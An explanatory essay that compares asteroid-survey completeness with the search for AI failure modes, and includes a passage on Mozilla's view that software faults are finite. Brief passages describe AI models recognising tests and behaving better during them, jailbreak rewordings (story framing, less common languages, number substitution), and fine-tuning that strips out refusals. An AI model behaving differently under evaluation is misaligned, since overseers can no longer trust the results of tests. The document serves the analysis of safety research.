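# Why AI risk has no fixed population to survey to completion

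## How an asteroid survey can be finished

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the work consists of searching AI systems for failure modes, which are distinct ways in which a system can cause harm or depart from what its makers intended. Researchers then try to fix what they find. Astronomers who search for near-Earth asteroids can estimate how much of their search is left. They have found roughly nine in ten of those more than a kilometre across, and they can attach a margin of error to that figure. AI safety researchers have no such figure for failure modes, and they disagree about whether they could ever have one.

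Astronomers measure a survey's progress by its completeness, which is the number of objects found divided by the estimated total. The total is hard to estimate because it includes objects that nobody has seen, and it also has to stay fixed during the search. A population is called closed if nothing joins or leaves it during the count, so that a search can in principle find every member, and open if its members change. The main reason to doubt that AI safety can use the same approach is that AI systems, and with them the ways they can fail, keep growing in number and kind. How seriously to take that doubt depends on what the asteroid count relies on.

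### A total from two partial searches

Suppose a first search of some region finds 100 objects. A second, independent search finds 80, and 60 of those are already on the first list. The second search has picked up 60 of the 100 listed objects, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of whatever is there. If its 80 finds are 60 per cent of the total, then:

total ≈ first count × second count / overlap = 100 × 80 / 60 ≈ 133

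The two searches together have listed 120 different objects out of an estimated 133, so the survey is about 90 per cent complete and about 13 objects remain to be found. That estimate is based entirely on how often the second search found objects that were already on the list.

This is capture-recapture, a method best known from ecology, where biologists mark and release animals, then count how many marked ones appear in the next catch. Its assumptions can fail badly. Suppose the region also holds 50 objects too dark for either search to detect. The counts would still be 100, 80 and 60, and the formula would still give 133, but the true total would be 183 and the true completeness 66 per cent. Smaller differences in visibility also make the estimate too low, because both searches tend to find the same easy objects, which inflates the overlap.

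Arrivals cause a different problem. Suppose 40 new objects enter the region between the two searches, and the second search again finds 60 per cent of what is there. It now finds 104 objects out of 173, of which 60 are on the first list, and the formula gives 100 × 104 / 60, or 173, which is the correct total for the day of the second search. An open population can therefore have an accurate denominator, but the search cannot be completed while objects keep arriving. If another 40 arrive before every later search, the number still unfound after each search settles at about 27.

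Asteroid astronomers use a related method. Harris and Chodas (2021) estimated the near-Earth population from how often surveys re-detect catalogued objects. They arrived at about 940 objects of roughly a kilometre or more, of which 95.5 per cent had been found. Deienno, Denneau and colleagues (2024), in *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes*, consider the method sound where re-detections are plentiful. Very faint objects are re-detected too rarely, so Harris and Chodas had to assume the shape of the curve for them.

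### Correcting for objects that are hard to see

Most recent estimates calculate how visible each kind of object is instead of assuming that all are equally visible. Deienno and colleagues did this for ATLAS, a set of four telescopes in Hawaii, Chile and South Africa used to warn of approaching asteroids. The telescopes detected 4,646 distinct near-Earth objects over eight years.

The team simulated a very large number of asteroids, spread over every sort of near-Earth orbit. Software used the telescopes' real pointing records to find which of these would have crossed the field of view, and when. For each crossing, the team calculated whether the camera would have detected the object, given its brightness, the telescope's sensitivity that night, and the signal lost when a fast-moving object smears its light across many pixels. This gave a detection probability for every combination of orbit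 and intrinsic brightness. If the telescopes would detect a quarter of the objects of some type, and they actually detected 50, then about 200 exist.

In practice, the software fits all the combinations at once. It sorts orbits and brightnesses into bins, then multiplies a trial population by the detection probabilities to get the expected number of detections, λ, in each bin. It adjusts the population to maximize the sum of (n ln λ − λ) over all bins, where n is the actual number of detections in each bin.

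The population estimate is the number of objects detected divided by the probability of detecting them, so an error in that probability carries into the estimate. The ATLAS telescopes have a nominal limit of magnitude 19.7 (larger numbers mean fainter objects), but the nightly records clustered nearer 19.2. Using the nominal limit would have overstated the chance of detecting large objects and so understated their number. Overcorrecting for smearing understates the chance of detecting small, fast objects and so overstates their number. Deienno and colleagues think this is why an earlier ATLAS study by Heinze and colleagues (2021) found so many more of them.

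Darkness is harder to correct for, because a telescope working in visible light cannot tell a large dark asteroid from a small bright one. The usual conversion is

diameter = 1,329 km × 10^(−H/5) / √p

where H is the absolute magnitude (the object's intrinsic brightness) and p is the share of light that its surface reflects. At H = 22.02, an object that reflects 14 per cent of the light is 140 metres across. One that reflects 5 per cent is about 235 metres across, and one that reflects 30 per cent is under 100. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, dealt with this by bringing in infrared observations from the WISE space telescope, since dark surfaces absorb more sunlight and give off more heat. From 428 objects they estimated that a little under a quarter of near-Earth objects belong to a dark group that typically reflects 3 per cent of the light, while the rest typically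 reflect about 17 per cent.

Surveys have still detected almost nothing on some types of orbit, and telescopes cover parts of the sky badly. Models fill these gaps with a physical theory of where the objects come from. NEOMOD 3 computes how asteroids drift out of eleven source regions in the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, and adds comets as a twelfth source. The theory can also be incomplete. The NEOMOD 3 fit assigned more dark objects to one source, a group of asteroids called the Phocaeas, than other observations support. Nesvorný and colleagues attribute this to either the small infrared sample or a missing source of dark objects on steeply tilted orbits.

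### The counts, and an argument about the denominator

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives the newest official counts by size. It lists 874 asteroids larger than a kilometre, with an estimated 50 left to find, and 11,373 larger than 140 metres, with an estimated 14,000 left. The search is therefore about 95 per cent complete for the first group and 45 per cent for the second. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) puts the agency's running total for all sizes at 43,227 asteroids.

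Even the count of kilometre-sized asteroids is less settled than "95 per cent" suggests. Deienno and colleagues estimated that there are 964 such objects, give or take about 30, of which the catalogue held 850, or 88 per cent, in February 2023. When they ran the calculation separately for each of the four telescopes, completeness ranged from 81 to 96 per cent, though both extremes came from the southern telescopes, which had only a year or so of data. NEOMOD 3 gives 830 objects, plus or minus 60, which is fewer than the 874 that NASA lists as already found, probably because most sizes in the catalogue are inferred from brightness alone, while NEOMOD 3 corrects for reflectivity. The brightness values also change, and revisions between October 2022 and March 2023 cut the number of catalogued objects above the kilometre threshold by 49.

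Evidence that does not depend on any model also supports the high percentages. When a survey has found nearly all of a class, new members should become scarce even as the searching improves. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that undiscovered large objects have become increasingly rare and that most new finds are small.

Estimates of the total number of asteroids in the 140-metre class differ. The NEOMOD 3 estimate is 20,000, plus or minus 2,000, while Deienno and colleagues use an ATLAS estimate of 30,600. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) averages three published completeness figures, of 38, 47 and 55 per cent, and infers a total of about 22,800. The table compares NASA's count of 11,373 discovered asteroids with each total and shows how many more discoveries are needed to reach 90 per cent, NASA's goal for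 this class.

| Source of the total | Estimated total | Completeness | Still to find for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesvorný and colleagues | 20,000 | 57% | 6,600 |
| Nugent and colleagues | 22,800 | 50% | 9,100 |
| NASA | about 25,400 | 45% | 11,500 |
| Deienno and colleagues, stricter brightness cut | 26,460 | 43% | 12,400 |
| Deienno and colleagues, looser brightness cut | 30,600 | 37% | 16,200 |

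(Using one count for every row is a simplification, since a looser cut also lets in more of the catalogued objects.)

The highest total is one and a half times the lowest, but it leaves almost two and a half times as many objects to find before the catalogue is 90 per cent complete. The catalogue gained about 870 objects of this size between mid-2023 and August 2025. At that pace, reaching 90 per cent would take about 16 years on the lowest total and 39 on the highest, though new telescopes should shorten both.

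Much of the gap comes from definitions. The figure of 30,600 counts everything brighter than H = 22.25, which at average reflectivity includes objects down to about 126 metres. Deienno and colleagues chose this cut because they did not know the reflectivity of most objects near it. With the cut at H = 22.02, which matches 140 metres at average reflectivity, their total drops to 26,460. Nesvorný and colleagues also found that smaller objects tend to be more reflective, so a cut by brightness includes many that are under 140 metres. Some disagreement remains even with the same cut. For objects brighter than H = 22.25, ATLAS data imply a completeness of 36 per cent, while data from the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona imply 44 per cent. Deienno and colleagues accept that Catalina is the better guide at this size because it detects fainter objects. The lower totals therefore have stronger support,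 but a completeness figure for this class can't be interpreted without knowing which total it assumes.

The argument is about a number that better data can determine. All parties agree on what they are counting and what would qualify as a member.

### What lets the count close

Much of that agreement comes from the size cut-off, without which the count could not realistically be finished. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a model population of 6.1 million near-Earth objects at least 10 metres across and 1.9 billion between 1 and 10 metres. The present catalogue holds about one in 44,000 of that total. The ten-year survey simulated in the paper, at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, should raise the number of catalogued near-Earth objects to about 127,000, still a tiny fraction. Astronomers can accept this because smaller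 objects do less damage. They can set the cut-off at 140 metres, below which an impact would no longer devastate a region, and finish the survey above that size. Such a cut-off requires a measurable property that tracks the harm.

The population of near-Earth asteroids above 140 metres also changes so slowly that a survey can treat it as fixed. Asteroids leave near-Earth space by falling into the Sun, hitting a planet or moving to other orbits, and new ones drift in from the main belt. NEOMOD gives a mean lifetime of 13.5 million years for near-Earth objects that come from the Phocaeas. In a population of steady size, the number of arrivals per year equals the number of members divided by their mean lifetime. If that lifetime held for all 20,000 objects above 140 metres, one newcomer would arrive roughly every 700 years. Lifetimes vary by source, but even a mean of one million years would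 bring only one newcomer every 50 years, while surveys find several hundred objects of this size each year.

Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can keep track of it. Its orbit works like the biologist's tag. They can predict where it will be "years, decades, and even centuries ahead", according to ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025), so they can recognise it when it returns and avoid counting it twice. They can also settle whether it is dangerous. The asteroid Apophis, 375 metres across, once had a possible collision date in 2068. Radar measures an asteroid's distance from the travel time of an echo and its speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) recounts how radar observations in March 2021 ruled out the remaining impact scenarios for Apophis. Together with optical data, they shrank the uncertainty in its position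 at its 2029 flyby from hundreds of kilometres to a few. When astronomers rule out an impact in this way, the result holds for at least the next century or so. If asteroids changed course unpredictably, the catalogue would go out of date, and even high completeness would be little evidence of safety.

Finally, asteroids do not react to observation, whereas some animals avoid a trap after their first capture, which makes recaptures too rare and the estimated total too large. An asteroid can stay out of a telescope's view for years if its orbital period is synchronized with the Earth's, but a simulation can reproduce this because it is a matter of geometry. The method of detection probabilities relies on imaginary asteroids, which can stand in for real ones because a real asteroid's path and brightness are the same whether or not a telescope is pointing at it.

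### Known unknowns, and the edges of the population

All these corrections could still miss a whole class of objects on orbits that no survey covers and no theory predicts. Nugent and colleagues looked for signs of such a class in past estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth. They first made their own estimate by simulating five million near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. Multiplied by 22,800 objects, this gives about one impact every 11,000 years. They compared this with estimates going back to 1941. An estimate from 1958, when astronomers had found very few near-Earth asteroids, was 4.6 impacts per 100,000 years, and two from the 2020s are 4 per 100,000 years. If the early catalogues had been missing a large class of dangerous orbits, later discoveries should have raised the estimates,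 and they have not. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the undiscovered objects are probably "known unknowns", on the same sorts of orbit as those already found.

The argument is reasonable but imprecise. The estimates that Nugent and colleagues compare run from 1 to 50 impacts per 100,000 years, which leaves room for a modest missing class, and their own figure rests on three simulated hits. They acknowledge that the argument also cannot exclude a bias that every survey has shared from the beginning. Better support, at least for large objects, comes from comparing surveys that look in different places. ATLAS covers southern skies that Catalina does not, and it detects more objects on steeply tilted orbits, yet their totals for the kilometre class, 964 and 936 respectively, agree well within the margins of error. Ground-based optical telescopes do share one well-understood bias, which is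 that they cannot look towards the Sun and so can miss asteroids that approach from the day side. ESA plans an infrared space telescope for the mid-2030s to cover that gap.

Some objects fall outside the closed population. Long-period comets take centuries to millions of years to orbit the Sun and spend nearly all of that time too far away to detect, so no survey of practical length can list them. Astronomers discover even shorter-period comets slowly. In the autumn of 2026 they announced the first new near-Earth comet in more than two years, which orbits the Sun every 22 years. Nugent and colleagues exclude interstellar objects, which come from other planetary systems and pass through this one, from their conclusion. Astronomers knew of only two at the start of 2025, and Nugent and colleagues could not rule out that surveys systematically miss a class of them. Each interstellar object passes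 through only once, so the set near the Earth is always changing, and astronomers cannot use a catalogue of past objects to predict the next.

Any protection against objects outside the count, such as comets, interstellar visitors and rocks below the size cut-off, comes from watching the sky continuously. This monitoring doesn't require an estimate of how many objects exist, and it is never finished. The Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System (ATLAS) was built for this purpose. Its telescopes detected three of the six small asteroids that surveys had spotted shortly before impact since it began operating, each of the three between one and three metres across.

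## The case that AI hazards can never be fully counted

A survey of large near-Earth asteroids can end because astronomers find them far faster than new ones arrive. The main argument that AI safety has no such end point is that developers and users keep creating failure modes while researchers look for them. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Searchers can finish a count only if new members stop arriving, or arrive too slowly to matter.
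2. The failure modes of AI depend on which systems exist, what each of them can do, and how and where people use them.
3. All of these are growing, and nothing now in place will stop the growth.
4. Some of the growth creates failure modes of a new kind, which defences against the old ones do not cover.

So some failure modes will be undiscovered at any given date, and the search will not end while the growth continues. A steady supply of new failure modes is enough for this argument to hold, even if their number is finite, researchers could eventually find each one, and the total on any one day can be estimated well.

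People who reject the conclusion dispute different premises. Advocates of a pause think governments could stop the growth, while some engineers think good design can remove whole classes of fault at once, including faults nobody has found yet. The growth is easy to document, although every measure of it leaves something out.

### The number of systems

Regulators have tried to give AI a cut-off like the 140-metre line for asteroids, based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above that line by about mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Many of its compute estimates are rough. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute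 from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, only two models exceeded 10^23 operations in 2020, but developers released more than 40 such models in 2023 alone. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects similar growth in the number of models above 10^26 operations. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how much developers invest and how many keep up with the leader. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

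| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Even the lowest projection rises sixfold in three years. These figures include only models that developers have disclosed and count each large training run once. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, are a single entry because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

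A more serious weakness is that training compute predicts an AI model's danger less well than size predicts an asteroid's. The AI company Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure is about most of the models, so the largest may well exceed that threshold. But the models that don't exceed it include some that advanced the frontier of capability, and a count that starts at 10^26 leaves those out.

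Public model repositories give a far larger number. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing AI models, reported more than 2 million public models in 2025. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, reports growth from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, which is about 2,500 new repositories a day, or roughly 40 per cent a year. Many are versions of other models. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face report of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a new layer of organisations that compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models before they reach users.

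A count of models in repositories includes models that nobody runs and misses those that companies offer only through their own services. Models that companies use only internally appear in neither a count of repositories nor a count of services. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside these labs. The company has begun to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, but none of these is a count of systems.

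### What each system can do

Unlike asteroids, which stay the same size between surveys, AI models become more capable from one generation to the next, and new abilities bring new ways to do harm. For example, a program with permission to run commands can delete a company's files, which a program that only produces text cannot do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks. In data through late 2025, that score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The acceleration came in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The research organisation METR separately measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and growth on that measure sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

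An index of this kind does not count capabilities, so a ten-point rise might bring one dangerous ability, a dozen or none. Measures taken during training also have gaps. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both published for their models, shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Totals of training compute include that stage but give it too little weight. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1-high took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and probably yielded far more capability per operation.

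A model's capabilities can also grow after release, as users get more out of it through better prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. Researchers call this elicitation. A list of what the model could do at launch can therefore go out of date even if its developer changes nothing.

### How and where systems fail

Failure modes also depend on the setting. Suppose an office can choose among 10 models, 20 tools and 30 kinds of task. That makes 6,000 combinations to test, and an eleventh model adds another 600, not counting cases where models interact with each other. Testing most combinations will reveal nothing new, but testers need some theory of how failures arise to know which ones to skip.

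Incident databases record the failures that people notice. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm and near-harm and groups together reports of the same event. The number of incidents is a poor measure of the number of failure modes. One failure mode, such as the cloning of a person's voice for fraud, can produce thousands of incidents, while a far more dangerous one may produce none until it causes a disaster. The total also rises with the number of users and the interest of journalists, even if each use is as safe as before. And the databases omit harms that victims fail to notice, cannot trace to an AI system or prefer to keep private.

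### What counts as one failure mode

AI researchers have no accepted rule for deciding whether two failures are the same, whereas astronomers can compare orbits to decide whether two sightings are of the same asteroid. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, but complies when the user asks for the recipe as part of a story, in a less common language, or with numbers in place of some letters. A tester could record this as one failure mode (the refusal depends on the wording), as three (one for each type of rewording), or as one for every prompt that works.

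That choice can determine the result of a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose one team logs 100 failures and a second team logs 80. If they count every prompt as a separate failure, perhaps only 4 will appear on both lists. The estimated total is then 100 × 80 / 4, or 2,000, and the teams have found 176 different failures, about 9 per cent of that total. If they instead sort the same results into broad types, the first team might have 10 types and the second 8, all of them among the first team's 10. The estimate is then 10 × 8 / 8, or 10, and the search looks complete. The same test results give totals that differ by a factor of 200, far more than the asteroid estimates differ.

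Researchers could settle on a unit by convention, much as astronomers settled on 140 metres, but a useful unit is hard to find. A complete list of broad types can still offer little protection, because attackers keep finding new ways to cause known types of failure, such as "gives harmful instructions". A list of individual prompts would never end. Failures also lack a property like diameter that researchers could measure beforehand to set aside the minor ones.

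### Searching changes what there is to find

Unlike asteroids, AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Two independent searches may then miss the same failures, which makes the estimated total too low.

When a developer blocks one way of getting a harmful answer, users who want that answer look for another, so the defence influences which failures appear next. In *R²AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory describe the usual safety training methods as static and say that developers have to keep updating them against new tasks and attacks. A list of AI failures can start to go out of date once people read it, because it helps defenders fix the failures and attackers copy them. Developers can also train a model to pass a published test, which removes the listed failures but may leave closely related ones in place.

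### How complete a search can get

A simple model shows how far a search can get while new hazards keep arriving. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its inputs for AI. Let N be the total number of hazards so far and U the number still undiscovered. Searchers find a fraction r of the undiscovered hazards each year, and the total grows at a rate g (both are continuous rates, like continuously compounded interest). Completeness, c, is 1 − U/N, and it changes at the rate

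dc/dt = r(1 − c) − gc

Discoveries push completeness up through the term r(1 − c), while growth in the total drags it down through gc. The two balance when

c = r / (r + g)

If r, the rate at which undiscovered hazards are found, equals g, the rate at which the total grows, completeness settles at 50 per cent. For it to settle at 90 per cent, r must be nine times g. If the total grows at 20 per cent a year, r must be 1.8, which means finding half of all undiscovered hazards about every four and a half months. Even then, the number of undiscovered hazards keeps rising. If the total starts at 1,000 with 100 undiscovered, ten years later it is about 7,400 with 740 undiscovered, and the search is still 90 per cent complete.

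Suppose instead that a constant number of new hazards, b, arrives each year. The undiscovered number then settles at the point where discoveries match arrivals:

U = b / r

With 100 arrivals a year and r = 0.5, there are always 200 undiscovered hazards. Completeness still approaches 100 per cent because the total keeps growing. It is 80 per cent when the total is 1,000 and 98 per cent when the total is 10,000.

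For frequent and individually small harms, such as wrong answers from a customer-service chatbot, completeness is the useful figure. If developers fix the faults they find and the faults do similar damage, a search that is 98 per cent complete prevents about 98 per cent of the damage. For a catastrophe that a single hazard could cause, the useful figure is the number of hazards left undiscovered. Suppose each of the 200 undiscovered hazards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Together they create a chance of about 2 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over 50 years, whether the list is 80 or 99.9 per cent complete.

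Replacing hazards has much the same effect as adding them. Suppose hazards disappear at a rate d as developers retire old systems, and new systems bring an equal number of new hazards, so the total stays constant. Much of what searchers have found then concerns systems that no longer exist, and completeness settles at r/(r + d), where r is the rate at which searchers find the remaining hazards. If r and d are both 0.5, the search stays half complete even though the total never grows.

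The model's assumption of a constant r is optimistic. It means that searchers find more hazards each year as hazards multiply, which requires more people or better tools. If they can find only a fixed number a year while the total grows exponentially, completeness falls towards zero. Searchers also tend to find the easiest hazards first, so r is likely to drop as the search goes on. However, AI systems can do some of the searching, and r might then rise as fast as g.

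### Staying ahead instead of finishing

Safety may not require a complete count of hazards. In a March 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed that, to be safe, a developer has to keep its "capability frontier" within its "safety range." The frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far, and the range extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Carlsmith names three things that help: safety progress, which extends the range; risk evaluation, which shows where the range and the frontier lie; and capability restraint, the ability to hold back when the next step would be unsafe. He compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers do not need a map of the whole cave, but they have to see and clear the slime in front of them before they move.

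The condition has to hold for as long as AI capabilities keep advancing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, adopt it in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They point out that the same kind of catastrophe can threaten at several stages. The first AGI might not be misaligned enough to cause a disaster, but a more powerful successor might be. They also argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they make less progress on safety at each level of capability.

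Carlsmith's diagram of the frontier and the range is illustrative, and he makes no claim about where the two lines are now. Sun and colleagues do claim to have evidence of this kind, reporting a "widening gap" between the capability and safety scores of leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They relate this gap to their laboratory's "AI-45° Law", a proposal that capability and safety should rise together along a 45-degree line.

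The evidence that the gap between capability and safety is widening is weak. It consists of a chart of leading models, based on data from the website aiben.ch, and accompanying text that reports much higher scores on capability than on safety. These scores describe the gap at one time, and only a comparison with earlier scores could show that it is widening.

A trend would also be hard to interpret, because the two scores come from different tests. If a student gets 80 in one exam and 60 in another, the second exam may have been harder. Adding easy questions to the safety tests would narrow the gap without making any model safer. For the same reason, a 45-degree line is meaningless unless using the same units on both axes can be justified. Carlsmith's safety range avoids this problem because it is a level of capability, but a safety score does not measure that range. A model could score 95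 per cent on a safety test and still be too powerful for anyone to control, if the test did not cover whatever made it dangerous. The chart therefore cannot show that the gap between the frontier and the safety range is widening, though it may well be.

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy, "safe-by-coevolution", which assumes that new risks will keep appearing. Developers would start with a system that they have verified to be within a safety margin, make sure that each upgrade stays within it, and repeat this indefinitely. This reasoning is inductive, so it depends on the check at each upgrade being correct. If the check were right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through 50 upgrades without a mistake would be about 61 per cent. Sun and colleagues expect some risks to exceed the safeguards, in which case they would halt the system and rebuild it from trusted components. This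 helps only if the damage is reversible.

### Earlier comparisons of AI with asteroids

Most comparisons of AI and asteroid risk do not address whether a count of hazards could be completed. RAND (2024) assessed both risks for the US government, together with nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. In *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* (2022), Seth Baum and three colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute drew the political lesson from asteroids that policymakers can learn to take a risk seriously even if it first strikes people as laughable. That lesson does not depend on whether AI hazards form a closed population.

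An article in Big Think presents asteroid tracking as a success and names advanced AI among the greater risks of the coming decades. It reports that the Spaceguard survey cut the estimated risk of an extinction-level impact from about 1 in 200 million a year to below 1 in 15 billion, at a cost of a few hundred million dollars. The estimate fell because astronomers looked and found nothing on a collision course. A search for AI failure modes is rarely as reassuring, because each one found is a problem to fix, whereas most asteroids found are harmless.

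The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that extinction by AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to work out a frequency, and no reliable theory to use in its place. They treat asteroids as an exception among extinction risks because scientists can estimate the probability. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and scientists can extend that relationship to large impacts nobody has observed. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because the system is purely physical. For AI, they cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it close to zero. The two figures differ by a factor of at least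 100, and few participants changed their minds during months of debate.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. Their conclusion supports the view that AI risk lacks a denominator, but it is not evidence that the risk is large or growing. To extrapolate from records of AI incidents as one would from small asteroid impacts, researchers would need to show that a chatbot's minor errors and a loss of human control over AI result from the same process at different scales, and there is little reason to think they do. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to assemble reference classes for AI risk and used the yearly chance of extinction by asteroid as an example. That chance is roughly the same from one century to the next, so it is a doubtful guide to a technology that changes every year.

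*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, makes a stronger version of the argument. It calls a probability canonical if people with different reasonable theories would arrive at about the same figure from the available evidence. Observations of an asteroid's orbit bear directly on whether it will hit the Earth, so they soon outweigh people's initial beliefs. Both optimists and pessimists expected a year without an AI catastrophe, so such a year gives neither group a reason to change its estimate. Some evidence may even widen their disagreement. If a new model finds many unknown software faults, one observer may conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, and another that the warning will prompt governments to act.

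This goes too far, because theories of AI catastrophe also predict smaller things, such as whether models will deceive their testers, and evidence about those can favour one theory over another. But no AI measurement yet settles a dispute the way a well-determined orbit does.

### Whether a longer list means more danger

Even if every figure about growth is accurate, the danger may not be growing. According to theCUBE Research, about 85.6 per cent of public models have fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. That means some 44,000 repositories get nearly all the use. Many of the others hold an existing model in a different file format or compressed to run on a smaller computer. Incident databases also grow when reporting improves, even if AI systems become no more dangerous.

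This criticism of repository counts is correct, and nobody should read 2.96 million as a number of hazards. It weakens the open-population argument less, because that argument requires only that some of the new arrivals be serious. Suppose one in a hundred is. In the earlier example, with 100 arrivals a year and r = 0.5, one serious hazard arrives each year, and the number still undiscovered settles at 2. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, as before, the combined chance is 0.02 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent when all 200 were serious. This hundredfold reduction may matter more for policy than whether the count can ever be completed.

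Popularity is also a poor way to pick out the serious cases. One skilled attacker may do more harm with a model that almost nobody else has downloaded than millions of people do with a popular one. Even a slightly changed variant can be dangerous, because a small amount of further training can remove the refusals that a developer built into a model. The result is a new entry with the old model's abilities and fewer of its safeguards. A variant that inherits both the faults and the defences of its parent makes the list longer but adds almost no danger. The entries that matter are those that gain an ability or lose a safeguard, and neither downloads nor training compute can identify them.

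## The case that software faults are finite and can all be found

Software developers have lived for decades with lists of faults that never seem to end, and some of them now expect to reach the end. The clearest statement of this view came in April 2026 from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. "The defects are finite", according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, and developers will at last be able to find them all. The defects in question are vulnerabilities, which are software faults that an attacker can exploit. (A zero-day is one that the developer does not yet know about.)

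The claim matters for AI risk because attackers can also use AI models to find vulnerabilities, and they would have fewer to find as developers removed them. The hunt for software faults is also an ongoing test of whether a search eventually stops finding new faults when the searcher's ability rises sharply. Mozilla says that within a few months computers went from being unable to find faults by reasoning through source code to excelling at it. Software faults are easier to count than an AI model's failure modes, because two reports concern the same fault if one correction to the code resolves both.

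### Mozilla's reasons

Mozilla's engineers first searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and fixed 22 security faults. They then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 in a single release. In April 2026 they made 423 security fixes in total. The twelvefold increase between the two models is consistent with both sides of the argument. The stronger model may have found most of a limited stock of faults, or the stock may be far larger than anyone had thought.

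Mozilla therefore argues from how people build software. Engineers designed Firefox in modules so that others could reason about whether each part is correct. Its complexity is limited, and an expert with enough time should be able to find any fault in it. Mythos Preview seems to match such experts, since Mozilla had found no category of vulnerability that humans can find and the model cannot. The model had also found no vulnerability that an elite human researcher could not have found, so Mozilla does not expect future models to uncover entirely new kinds of vulnerability.

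A fixed program has a finite number of lines, so the number of faults in it is almost certainly finite, but it is less certain that anyone can find them all. A tool that finds every kind of fault can still miss many faults of each kind, just as a telescope that can detect dark asteroids will miss some of them. A fault beyond both human experts and current models could not have turned up in Mozilla's sample, so the absence of such faults there is weak evidence that none exist.

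Mozilla also argues that making faults easier to find favours defenders. An attacker needs only one fault, but a defender has to deal with all of them. When finding a fault takes a skilled person months, the attacker can spend those months on one weak point, and the defender cannot cover everything. If finding faults takes almost no effort, the defender can find the same ones and fix them first.

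A footnote makes the argument conditional on software staying comprehensible to people. As AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and their faults may then grow more complex at least as fast as the search tools improve. Mozilla regards keeping critical software comprehensible as essential. This condition also limits how far the argument extends to AI models, since nobody designed the inside of a neural network for people to read.

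### How a search runs dry

Researchers had a way to test for a finite supply of faults long before AI could search code. The simplest fault-depletion model is the earlier model of AI hazards without any new arrivals. If a program starts with N faults and r is again the rate at which searchers find the remaining ones, then

finds per year = r × (N − faults found so far)

A graph of yearly finds against the total found is a straight line that falls to zero at N. If searchers find 50 faults a year at the start and 25 a year once they have found 100, the line reaches zero at 200.

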